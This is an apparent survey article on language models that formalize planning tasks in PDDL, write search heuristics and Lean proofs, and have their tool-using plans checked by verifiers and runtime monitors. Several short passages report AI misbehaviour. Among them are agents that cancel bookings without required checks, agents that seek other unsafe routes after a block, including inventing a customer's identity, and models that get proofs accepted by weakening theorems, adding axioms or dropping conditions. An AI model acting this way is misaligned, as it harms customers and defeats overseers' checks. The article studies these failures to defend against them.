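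Suppose a dispatcher writes: "The truck and two parcels are in Paris. Take both parcels to London and bring the truck back." If a domain file already defines loading, driving and unloading, the model only has to write the task file:

```
(:objects truck1 - truck  p1 p2 - package  paris london - city)
(:init (at truck1 paris) (at p1 paris) (at p2 paris)
       (route paris london) (route london paris))
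(:goal (and (at p1 london) (at p2 london) (at truck1 paris)))
```

A parser checks the syntax, and the planner finds a six-step plan: load both parcels, drive to London, unload both and drive back. VAL can confirm it. Finally, a program or another model turns the formal actions into instructions for the driver. A mistake can enter at several points:

| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| The model leaves out a bracket | The parser rejects the file |
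| The model leaves out the route from London to Paris | The planner finds no plan |
| The model leaves the truck's return out of the goal | The planner can stop after five steps, VAL accepts the plan, and the truck stays in London |
| The last stage drops a step | The formal plan is correct, but the driver's instructions are not |

If the model also writes the domain file, it can get the rules wrong. For example, if it omits the requirement that a truck be in the same city as a parcel to load it, the planner may produce a plan in which the truck loads parcels from another city.

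### Large tasks with simple rules

Formalizing the problem should help most with large tasks, because the description grows much more slowly than the number of possible states. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways and ten blocks in about 59 million, but a problem file for ten blocks only has to give ten positions and a few other facts.

*Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared direct planning with writing the task file for a solver, using 200 Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. The models were given the domain file and a prose description of each problem. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B each solved at most 20% of the 30-block problems when they planned directly. When Gemini 3 Flash wrote the task file instead, it was right every time, even with 100 blocks.

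Qwen, an older model without reasoning training, stayed above 70% up to 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100 blocks. Its most common errors were adding facts about the starting state and leaving out goals. When the researchers gave it one sentence at a time and asked for one line of PDDL, it reached 100% again, so it struggled with the length of the description, not the meaning of the sentences.

The comparison is slightly uneven. The solver often ran out of time on the larger problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a file as a success if it matched the reference file exactly. A direct planner had to produce the whole plan, while a formalizer got credit for a correct file even if the solver could not find a plan in time. However, exact matching may have rejected some correct files that were written differently.

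These results seem to conflict with those of Corrêa and colleagues from May 2026, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro directly solved 34 of 45 Blocksworld tasks in a set with up to 477 blocks. The most obvious difference is that Gemini 3.1 Pro is stronger than the three models that failed at 30 blocks. It also received the starting state and goal in PDDL, whereas the other models had to extract the starting state from pages of prose. With the same PDDL input, even DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, solved 19 of the 45 tasks, although some of them were small. Neither study separates the effect of the model from that of the input. Together they show that some models fail at 30 blocks, but this does not establish the more general claim by Jiang and colleagues that direct planners do not scale.

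Formalizing can also fail on large tasks, because people often describe them briefly. A sentence like "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" can require thousands of lines of PDDL. Jiang and colleagues wrote 270 descriptions of this kind in four domains. When models wrote the PDDL directly, accuracy fell by more than half in some domains. When they instead wrote a short Python program to generate the task file, the best models succeeded at every size tested. On the larger problems in two domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 1.5 to nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens to write the PDDL as to write the program.

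A short program is also easier for a person to review than thousands of facts, but one error in the program can affect many facts. In a domain about serving sandwiches, a faulty line in Qwen's loop assigned children to the wrong tables.

### When direct planning does better

Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, gave models a harder translation job in August 2026. Their descriptions named the available actions but left out the preconditions and effects, so a formalizer had to work out the rules and write both PDDL files. The test had 106 problems in four domains, and a simulator that the models could not access tried out each final plan. These are the results for five systems that all used DeepSeek v4 Flash:

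| System | Who finds the plan | Faulty PDDL syntax | No plan found | Plan failed | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | planner | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | model | | | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |
| ISR-LLM, which checks its own plans | model | | | 32 | 74 (69.8%) |
| NL2Plan | planner | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL | planner | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 (34.9%) |

Asking the model directly for a plan worked much better than using either of the older formalizing systems. Syntax errors were those systems' largest problem, but not the only one. Even among the 72 problems for which NL2Plan wrote usable PDDL, it solved 48, or 67%, compared with 74.5% for direct planning.

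PDDLCoder did best because it works like a coding agent. It can write the files, test their syntax, run the planner and revise the files for up to 50 rounds. It solved the problem with the most objects, while step-by-step reasoning solved none with more than 100. PDDLCoder solved 16 more problems, but it read about 70 times as many tokens per problem as step-by-step reasoning and wrote more than four times as many.

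This approach also needs a model that can write PDDL. With Llama 4 Scout, PDDLCoder solved none of the 106 problems, and 99 of its attempts failed because of syntax errors. The ranking of the older systems changed from model to model, and the researchers ran each combination only once.

Both approaches do worse when a problem includes unusual rules. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one-sentence constraints to Blocksworld problems and to a game about finding a coin in a house. A single constraint often halved the success rate. With or without the constraints, models did better overall when they planned directly than when they wrote the problem for a solver. The study dates from October 2025 but now includes newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash.

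A short sentence can be hard to formalize because it may require changes to several actions and the goal. One of the constraints, for example, is "If you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after." A model that writes the plan itself only has to add two steps after moving the red block, picking up the yellow block and putting it down. In PDDL, an action's preconditions can refer only to the current state, not to the previous action. A model that writes the PDDL therefore has to invent a fact, such as "yellow must move next", that becomes true when the arm releases the red block. While this fact is true, the arm may not pick up any other block. Moving the yellow block makes it false again, and the goal must require it to be false, or the plan could end too soon.

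PDDL3, a later version of the language, has special notation for some constraints, but models did worse with it because they made more syntax errors. They also usually did worse when they wrote the problem for Z3, a solver that looks for values that satisfy a list of logical conditions.

Formalizing the problem for a solver held up better than direct planning with 50 blocks or meaningless names, but this advantage disappeared when Huang and colleagues added constraints. With 50 blocks, the constraints cut the success rates of the better DeepSeek models by more than half.

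Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from how much the model had to write. Formalizing did very well when the model received the rules in PDDL and only had to describe a situation. It did worse when the model also had to write the rules, unless the model had tools for finding its mistakes.

In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, another example of the easier case, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, to write task files for domains whose rules were already in PDDL. With a planner, it solved 78% of delivery problems and 87.3% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. The best of six larger models planning directly solved 56.8% and 82%. The small model had an advantage on the delivery problems because it had trained on similar ones, but it had not trained on Blocksworld.

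### Repairing a task until the planner can solve it

When a parser or planner fails, its error message can help the model correct the file. In the dispatcher's example, the planner might report that the truck can't return to Paris. The model would then add the missing route, and the planner would find the six-step plan. Jiang and colleagues describe a similar repair, in which a delivery task had no solution until the model added a missing connection between two places.

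How much repair helps depends on how good the first draft is. Training alone raised the planner's success rate on Llama's files from 9.7% to 80.1%, and adding up to five rounds of repair raised it only to 80.7%. PDDLCoder's model, which had no such training, solved 68 of the 106 problems when it could only write and edit files, and 95 when it could also run the planner and get other feedback. A version that used the tools in a fixed order solved only 60, so letting the model choose its next step also helped.

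Repair can also make a correct file wrong. If the road back to Paris is closed, the planner is right that no plan exists, and a model that adds the route introduces an error. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) found in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* that repair sometimes damaged good files. On one set of 60 tasks, 40 of GPT-4.1-mini's first drafts matched the reference file apart from the names of objects, but only 34 did after repair. Part of the feedback came from a model acting as a critic. In a sample of 24 outputs, this critic rejected 8 files that a human reviewer considered faithful to the description, so it may have prompted changes to files that were already correct.

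If the model leaves a road out of the problem it writes, the task becomes harder, and the planner may report that it has no solution. But if the model leaves out a goal or a precondition, the task becomes easier, so the planner finds a plan and nothing prompts a repair. A loop that stops when the planner succeeds will therefore tend to remove mistakes that make the task too hard and keep those that make it too easy.

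Running VAL afterwards does not help, because it checks the plan against the same faulty file. In every experiment by Rosa and colleagues, VAL accepted plans for the same share of tasks as the planner solved. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but on one set of tasks, 4 of the 59 files GPT-5.5 wrote described a different task from the reference despite passing every check, including the critic's.

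PDDLCoder looks for such mistakes in the plan instead of the file. In a separate call, the model receives the original description and the plan, but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that could not work. In a domain where a robot moves rings between pegs, the planner often produced plans that pulled a ring out from under another one, because the model had not written a rule against it. This mistake is easier to notice in the plan than as a missing precondition in the PDDL. In the simulator, 28 of the 106 plans failed without this review, and 9 failed with it. How well the review works depends on the model, however, and 31 plans failed when Gemma 4 31B both wrote the PDDL and reviewed the plans.

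### Letting the model guide the search

A model can also help a planner that already has the correct PDDL files by writing a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions remain between a state and the goal. Greedy best-first search, a common method, always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, so better estimates reduce the number of states it has to explore.

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write Python heuristics for eight competition domains. The prompt included the domain file, two training tasks and example heuristics for two other domains. Each model wrote 25 candidates per domain, and the researchers kept the one that solved the most training tasks.

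DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld, for example, estimates how many actions are left to reach the goal. For each block in the wrong place, it adds two actions for the block itself and two for every block above it. Suppose block A is on B, B is on C, and the goal is to have all three on the table. Block A adds 2 to the estimate, and B adds 4 because A is on top of it, for a total of 6. The task takes only four actions (lift A, put it down, lift B, put it down), but the heuristic counts the removal of A twice.

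This mistake cannot make a plan invalid. The planner itself works out which actions apply and what they change, and it returns a plan only when it reaches the goal. The heuristic affects only the order in which the planner explores states. The truck example with one package has six states, so the planner would soon find the plan even if the heuristic returned random numbers. With ten trucks and a hundred packages, bad estimates could keep it searching until it ran out of time.

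A heuristic can also make the planner miss a plan by labelling a solvable state as a dead end, because many planners discard states with that label. When there seem to be too few spanners, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Spanner avoids this by adding a million to the estimate, which moves the state to the back of the queue without discarding it.

The researchers tested the chosen heuristics on 720 new tasks, many of them far larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, for example, the training tasks had at most 29 blocks and the test tasks had up to 488.

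| Heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved (of 720) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| FF, a standard heuristic | Python | 243 |
| Written by a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Python | 214 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Python | 305 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Python | 373 |
| Best traditional heuristic tested | C++ | 324 |
| Best learned heuristic, without a language model | C++ | 371 |

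DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved more tasks than any others, even though they ran in a slow planner meant for teaching. In Blocksworld they solved 66 tasks, compared with 24 for FF in the same planner, but in Floortile they solved only 4 to FF's 10. The small model's heuristics solved fewer tasks than FF, but the plans they led to were still valid.

The same model can be more useful as a programmer than as a planner. In the 2026 study by Corrêa and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 solved 44% of the tasks in the same eight domains by planning directly, while its heuristics solved 52% in the earlier study. The tasks were not identical, though the researchers chose their sizes in the same way. Direct planning did much better than the heuristics in Childsnack. The heuristics were also far cheaper to use. DeepSeek-R1 wrote all 25 candidates for a domain for about 77 cents, and the planner could then use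 the chosen one on any number of tasks without calling the model again.

*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) applies the same idea to tasks with numerical quantities, using heuristics written in Rust. In *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026), Gestrin and Seipp removed the need for a new heuristic in each domain. They had three open models repeatedly rewrite heuristics in C++ and kept the programs that did well on training tasks. In eight domains not used for training, the best evolved heuristic solved more tasks than the strongest heuristic designed by people. Each run cost about $16 to $33.

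### When the plan has to be the cheapest

In optimal planning, an incorrect heuristic can slow the search and also make it return a plan that isn't the best. Suppose the truck from the earlier example can reach London in 6 hours through the tunnel or 8 by ferry, and the tunnel entrance and the port are both 3 hours from Paris. If the heuristic estimates 7 more hours from the tunnel entrance instead of the true 3, A* estimates 10 hours in total for the tunnel route, finishes the ferry route first and returns this valid but slower plan as the best.

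To rule this out, the heuristic must never overestimate the cost of reaching a goal, a property called admissibility. Testing on examples can't establish admissibility, because it has to hold in every state of every task. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol write each heuristic together with a proof that Lean could check. The proof must show that the estimate is zero at every goal and that no action lowers it by more than the action's cost. Since the estimate must fall to zero along any plan, and can't fall by more than the plan costs, the starting estimate can't exceed the cost of any plan.

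For lifts, the model's heuristic estimates the remaining actions by counting two for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger on board, and one for each other floor where the lift still has to stop. The estimate falls by one when a passenger boards or gets out, and by at most one when the lift moves between floors. Since each action adds 1 to the plan's length, the estimate never falls faster than the plan grows.

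GPT-5.6 Sol produced heuristics with accepted proofs for all 13 domains in the October 2026 study. On 900 competition tasks, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 281, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner. On 270 tasks from three domains that the researchers had not published before the experiments, LeanPlan found optimal plans for 67 and Scorpion for 51.

The proofs can rely on assumptions about the tasks, such as that no block has two others directly on top of it. LeanPlan checks these assumptions before it starts and refuses to use the heuristic if any fails. One check exposed an error in the competition's training tasks, where a floor tile was listed as clear although a robot was standing on it. The guarantee covers only the plans that LeanPlan returns, so failing to find a plan does not prove that none exists.

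## Can models supply machine-checked proofs with their plans?

LeanPlan's proofs are about heuristics, but a model can also write a proof that a plan works. Most plans don't need one. If a truck has to take two parcels to London, VAL can quickly replay the plan, and a proof would add nothing. A proof becomes useful when a claim covers too many cases to replay.

### Too many cases to replay

A generalized plan is a program that takes any task of a given kind and returns a plan for it. Suppose a model writes such a program for a truck that starts in Paris and must deliver parcels from there to London: "For each parcel, load it in Paris, drive to London and unload it." VAL accepts the program's plan for one parcel. With two parcels, the plan fails at step 4 because the truck is in London and the second parcel is in Paris. Adding "drive back to Paris" to each trip fixes this, and VAL would then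 accept the plans for two, three or fifty parcels. But nobody can test every number of parcels, so testing alone can't show that the program always works.

The same problem arises with a single plan if its next step depends on what happens. An agent that handles airline bookings may have to look up a reservation before it knows whether the rules allow it to cancel. Its plan then has a branch for each answer. A run follows only one branch, with one set of dates and fares, so a successful run is no evidence about the other branches.

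### How Lean checks a proof

The corrected truck program works for every number of parcels, which can be proved by induction. Let P(n) be the claim that if the truck and n parcels are in Paris, the agent can carry out the program's plan, which ends with all n parcels in London and the truck in Paris. P(0) is true because there is nothing to do. If P(n) is true, so is P(n + 1), because the first trip delivers one parcel and brings the truck back to Paris, where n parcels remain, and by P(n), the plan can deliver those too. So P(0) implies P(1), P(1) implies P(2), and so on. This proof fails for the first version of the program because its truck never comes back.

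Lean checks such arguments by treating every statement as a type and every proof of the statement as an object of that type. Programming languages use types to keep different kinds of data apart, so that a program can't, for instance, divide a date by a name. In Lean, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
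theorem combine (A B : Prop) (a : A) (f : A → B) : B := f a
```

The text before `:=` is the theorem that B is true, given a proof `a` of A and a function `f` from proofs of A to proofs of B. The proof is `f a`, which applies the function to `a`. Lean only has to check that `f` accepts a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If the proof were just `a`, Lean would reject it because `a` is a proof of A, not B. With P(0) as A and P(1) as B, this theorem is the first step of the parcel argument.

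Writing every proof in this form would be impractical, so people usually write commands called tactics, such as "use induction on the number of parcels". Lean runs the tactics to build the full proof, and a small program called the kernel then checks its types. A faulty tactic or a mistake by the model can waste time, but neither can make a correct kernel accept an invalid proof.

A reader still has to check what the proof assumes. Lean lets authors mark a gap with `sorry` and add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, counts a proof as valid only if the kernel accepts it, it contains no `sorry`, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and on assumptions the author has declared by name. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* adds that the code should belong to a project that fixes the versions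 of Lean and its libraries, so that other people can compile it.

### A program for every task, with its proof

In September 2026, Stein, Jain and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write generalized plans and proofs that the plans always work (*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*). Earlier automatic methods had done this only in simple cases, such as clearing a single block or delivering packages with one vehicle.

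Their main example is the Spanner domain. A man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picks up spanners on the way, and has to tighten every nut at the gate. Each spanner works only once. The method has four stages:

1. **Translation.** An ordinary program, not a language model, converts the PDDL domain into Lean. Objects become numbers, and each relation becomes a function that returns true or false. Each action becomes two functions, one for its preconditions and one for its effects.
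2. **Program.** The model writes the generalized plan in Lean. For Spanner, the program makes the man walk to the gate, pick up every spanner he passes, and use a different one on each nut. Lean has to accept the code, and VAL has to accept its plans for six small tasks. If either rejects them, the model receives the error and tries again.
3. **Proof.** The model writes a proof that the program always works, and revises it if Lean reports an error.
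4. **Check.** Lean's kernel checks the finished proof.

In one small task, the path runs from the shed through two locations to the gate, with a spanner at each location and two loose nuts at the gate. The program's plan has seven actions: walk, pick up a spanner, walk, pick up the other spanner, walk to the gate, and tighten the two nuts. VAL could check that plan without Lean.

The theorem is that the program returns a valid plan for every starting state and goal that satisfy the domain's constraints.

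People had to write the constraints, because PDDL has no way to specify which tasks belong to a domain. For Spanner, the path must be a single line with no loops, there must be at least as many spanners as nuts, every nut must start loose, and the goal must be to tighten them all. Without the constraint on spanners, the theorem would be false, because a task with three nuts and two spanners has no plan, and the model's program would tighten two nuts and skip the third.

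The researchers also gave the model invariants, facts that stay true throughout every plan, such as "every nut is either tightened or loose". The model could have derived these from the starting conditions and the actions. It still had to prove that no action makes them false.

The researchers gave the model a strategy for each domain. Language models had produced these strategies in an earlier study, and the researchers checked and revised them where necessary. The experiment therefore tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could program a known strategy and prove it correct, not whether it could find one.

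All 13 programs passed their six tests, ten of them on the first attempt. For seven domains, the model then wrote an accepted proof in two to four calls. For the other six, its response was that the proof was too complex to write all at once. The researchers let it start with a sketch that had gaps, then fill in and correct one piece at a time. This worked for five of the six, so 12 of the 13 domains had a proof in the end. The table shows six of the domains. "Pieces" are the definitions, lemmas and theorems the model wrote.

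| Domain | Pieces in the program | Pieces in the proof | Calls to the model for the proof | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 minutes |
| Logistics | 16 | 46 | 3 | 20 minutes |
| Blocksworld | 10 | 42 | 24 | 30 minutes |
| Spanner | 9 | 46 | 36 | 49 minutes |
| Rovers | 17 | 66 | 45 | 54 minutes |
| Transport | | no proof | | |

The proofs took far longer than the programs. In Spanner, the model needed less than 4 minutes for the program and about 46 minutes for the proof. The 12 successful runs took about five hours in total. Each finished program can then produce plans for any number of tasks without another call to the model.

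The exception was Transport, in which several vehicles deliver packages. The new Transport program has no proof, but it solved every task in the easy and medium tests from the 2023 planning competition. It may well work every time, since the researchers had proved by hand that an earlier program for this domain does.

For Rovers, by contrast, the researchers had no handwritten proof and now have one that Lean has checked. Direct planning also did badly in this domain in the tests by Corrêa and colleagues.

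A model can sometimes get Lean to accept a file that doesn't prove the intended theorem. It might add a condition that makes the theorem easier, redefine one of its symbols, or rely on an extra axiom. Stein and colleagues therefore compared the final theorem with the original, listed the axioms its proof used, and rejected any code that changed Lean's notation. They also rebuilt each file from scratch and ran a separate checker on it, in case the model had bypassed Lean's proof-checking kernel.

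The theorem requires only that the plans work, so the truck program that delivers one parcel at a time would satisfy it, even though it makes fifty round trips for fifty parcels. The proof also doesn't cover the translation from PDDL. The researchers argue on paper that their translation preserves a task's meaning, but Lean doesn't check the program that performs it.

### A plan with branches

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, Soteria, that checks plans for agents that use tools, such as an airline's booking system. A model writes the plan as a flowchart. Each arrow can be a call to a tool, and conditions on earlier results determine which arrow the agent follows. Soteria turns the plan and the rules into logical conditions, and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, tries to prove them, so the model does not write the proof.

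Suppose a customer asks an airline to cancel reservation RES123. Two of the airline's rules apply:

- Before cancelling, the agent must confirm that the customer has not already flown any of the flights.
- The agent may cancel only within 24 hours of booking.

The model proposes this plan:

1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

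The customer's booking time is unknown during verification, so the verifier treats the number of hours since booking as a variable and follows both branches, logging the calls the agent would make on each. On the branch where the agent refuses, it cancels nothing, so it breaks neither rule. On the branch where it cancels, the condition in step 3 guarantees that the booking is at most 24 hours old, so the agent obeys the second rule.

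The first rule becomes a condition on the log that every cancellation must come after a check on the same reservation which found that the customer had flown none of the flights. The log on this branch contains a cancellation but no such check, so Dafny returns an error, and Soteria reports to the model which rule the plan breaks. Before the agent calls any tools, the model can add the missing check and a branch that refuses the cancellation if the customer has flown any of the flights.

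Running the faulty plan might not have revealed the mistake. If the customer had flown none of the flights, the plan would have cancelled the reservation correctly. In one of the airline tests, GPT-5.4-mini cancelled two reservations without checking whether any of the flights had been flown, and it still received full credit on the benchmark because the database ended up in the expected state.

Soteria also checks that a plan can't get stuck. For example, a plan might have one branch for bookings less than 24 hours old and another for bookings more than 24 hours old. It would fail this check because a booking exactly 24 hours old fits neither branch.

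A model drafted the rules from the written policies, and people reviewed them. The researchers went through each policy clause by clause and wrote any rules the model had missed. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules in all. They corrected some rules and added others later, while examining the results.

The benchmarks have 207 tasks in total. A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without breaking a rule. Each cell below shows the best result without Soteria, from either the model alone or the model with one of three other safeguards, followed by the result with Soteria.

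| Model | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (114 tasks) | Files and documents (43 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

With Soteria, no model broke a rule on any task. This result comes from a second part of the system, a monitor that checks each call against the rules just before the agent makes it and blocks any call that would break one. The researchers used the same rules to count violations, so a working monitor almost guarantees a perfect score.

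Verifying the plans achieved much less by itself. GPT-5.4-mini broke no rules in 74% of the airline tasks with an unverified plan and 80% with a verified one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 54% and 56%. A verified plan guarantees good behaviour only if the agent follows it, and the agent is a language model that may not. Soteria has a strict mode that allows only the steps in the plan, but this also blocks harmless steps, such as looking up a second reservation that the customer asks about.

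The higher success rates are better evidence that the plans help. In the retail tasks, Opus 4.6 on its own often gathered the right information and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change. It made the expected type of change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. With Soteria, whose plan named the change to make, it did so in all of these tasks.

A plan can also include a step that must follow an action. For example, one rule for the file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A safeguard that only blocks bad calls can't enforce this rule, because the agent breaks it by not making a call. Soteria can reject a plan that leaves out the reading step.

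Opus 4.6 completed fewer of the file tasks with Soteria (18.6%) than without safeguards (30.2%), if tasks where it broke the rules count as completed. Soteria's advantage over other safeguards also shrank when the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini three attempts at each plan instead of eight and ran the airline tasks five times. Soteria then averaged 50.8%, compared with 48.0% for the best of the other safeguards in that comparison. An airline task with Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without it, partly because the model wrote a new plan each time the customer replied.

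### A certificate for each action

In a design from May 2026, Koomullil attaches a certificate to each action instead of verifying the whole plan in advance. The certificate records the action, the state before it and the state after it. It also contains proofs that the action's precondition held, that its postcondition holds, and that carrying out the action in the first state produces the second. A certificate for a whole run links the individual certificates by requiring each action to start in the state where the previous one ended. The language model only proposes actions, and a small program decides whether to carry them out.

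Suppose an agent proposes to delete a file. The precondition might be that the file is in the agent's own folder and that the agent has deleted fewer than five files so far. If the file is a system file, no proof of the precondition can exist, so the program blocks the deletion.

Koomullil, who works at the company Ascendr, tested the gate on 18 unsafe file operations. Koomullil had planned to trick GPT-5 into proposing them, but it nearly always refused, so the test used operations inserted directly. The gate blocked 12 of the 18, well short of its 95% target. A simple list of forbidden patterns blocked 5, and an agent with no gate blocked none. The gate also allowed all six legitimate deletions and similar operations in the test.

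The gate let through six operations that the test counted as unsafe. The proofs were sound, but the rules in force allowed all six. Five were deletions within the limit of five, and the gate blocked the next deletion in that series. The other operation moved a recently changed file, which no rule prohibited.

Agents may also fail to complete their tasks when unsafe actions are blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of customer-service agents in which a safeguard stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, partly because they looked for other unsafe routes, such as inventing a customer's identity. Soteria's plans address this problem by showing the agent a permitted way to continue after a block.

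### How long the plans are

Another way to verify a plan is model checking, in which a program examines every state that a formal model of the system can reach. This becomes impractical as plans get longer, because the number of states grows quickly.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies of safety in language-model agents and found none that demonstrated model checking on tasks of realistic length, such as software repairs that may take hundreds of actions. They report that existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions. The review is not exhaustive. When the researchers repeated their May search in September 2026, they found ten relevant studies it had missed.

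Soteria came later and uses a different method, but its plans are short too. In one experiment on the airline tasks, the median plan had eight steps or stages. Soteria also rejects any plan that returns to an earlier step. Length was a problem even for plans this short. When the model could build its plans from smaller procedures that Soteria had already verified, 65 of 68 passed, compared with only 38 of 60 when it had to write everything as one plan.

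Proofs by induction avoid this limit. The Spanner proof works whether the path has two locations or ten thousand, because the man does the same thing at each one. It is much less clear how induction would help with a long software repair, where each step may differ from the last.

### Mathematics as the largest test

Mathematicians need proofs of general claims far more often than dispatchers do, and models have written many more proofs for them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), drawing on the repository, reports that about 42% of the main results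 came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

The first errors emerged within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated the argument in one of them, and the other two depended on that argument. It also revised 14 more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). It is unclear whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs. They probably did not, because Lean's kernel would normally reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign. If they did, the Lean code either proved the result in another way or proved something else.

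Machine-checked proofs matter most when there is too much for people to read. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results OpenAI announced to be correct or fixable, but worries about serious errors in the proofs that the proof checker Lean has not checked. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, and only one had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked results first.

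Formalizing a proof can take less time than discovering it. In September 2026, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took 17. In Spanner, by contrast, the proof took more than ten times as long as the program, although the researchers had supplied the strategy.

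Theorems are easier to state formally in planning than in mathematics. Once people have written a domain's constraints, a program can produce the rest of the theorem from the PDDL file, and the theorem has the same form in every domain. In mathematics, each new result needs its own formal statement, and the Lean code may also differ from the paper it accompanies. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led from Cambridge found a mismatch between the Lean and written versions of the Navier–Stokes proof, although the team's leader thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

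## Does the checked formal statement say what was meant?

VAL checks a plan against PDDL files, and Lean checks a proof against a theorem. Neither program compares the files or the theorem with the original request, so a mistake in translating the request can pass every later check.

Suppose a model writes the domain file for the truck that takes a package from Paris to London, and leaves one precondition out of the unload action:

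| | Intended rule | Rule the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| To unload a package in city X | truck at X; package in truck | package in truck |

The planner now returns a two-step plan that loads the package in Paris and unloads it in London. Unloading in London requires only that the package be in the truck, so the package ends up there even though the truck never leaves Paris. VAL accepts this plan. A lower-bound certificate could prove that no plan is shorter, and Lean would accept a proof that the same method delivers any number of packages. These results are correct for the formal task, but a driver could not deliver a package this way.

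The faulty file also accepts the correct plan, "load, drive, unload", so trying it on good plans would not reveal the mistake.

No program can determine whether a specification matches a request, because it would need to know the set of outcomes the user has in mind, which only the user knows (*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, 2026). Researchers therefore rely on people or other models to judge whether a formalization is faithful.

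### Statements that compile and mean something else

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in mathematics in *Beyond Compilation*. Each system had to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. If a translation compiled, meaning that Lean accepted it as well formed, two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded how well its meaning matched the original, from 0 to 10. A translation counted as faithful if both gave it at least 9.

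The main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2. It could get a draft from a specialized model, search Lean's mathematical library, and run its code through Lean to get error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted only 57.7%. Three people reviewed all 67 rejected translations, and the majority found 54 of them unfaithful. Unfaithful translations therefore account for at least 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures. The judges' acceptances were more reliable than their rejections, since an expert confirmed 67 of 70 accepted translations.

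One of the rejected translations has a subtle error. The textbook says that a group of square matrices (a nonempty set closed under products and inverses) contains the identity matrix. The Lean version looks equivalent but is false, because Lean's library uses the zero matrix as the "inverse" of any matrix that has none. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition without containing the identity. Gemini and one of the three reviewers each gave this translation 10 out of 10.

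Anyone who tried to prove that statement would fail and might discover the mistake. A statement that is too weak gives no such warning, because it is easier to prove. Some of the other systems in the study, which translated each statement in one attempt, wrote statements that were true by definition or had conditions nothing could meet.

Error messages from Lean helped the agent less than the compilation rate suggests. Zhang and colleagues ran it with every combination of its three tools. On average, access to Lean's feedback raised the share of statements that compiled by 49.3 points, but the share accepted as faithful by only 27.2. The other 22.1 points, nearly half of the gain, were translations that compiled but were not accepted as faithful. The agent's design probably contributed, because a run ended as soon as Lean accepted the code. If a condition wouldn't compile, the model could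 drop it. The prompt asked the model to check the meaning, but nothing enforced this.

### What newer models change

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. Only GPT-5.2 judged the results this time, so the table uses its verdicts alone for every system.

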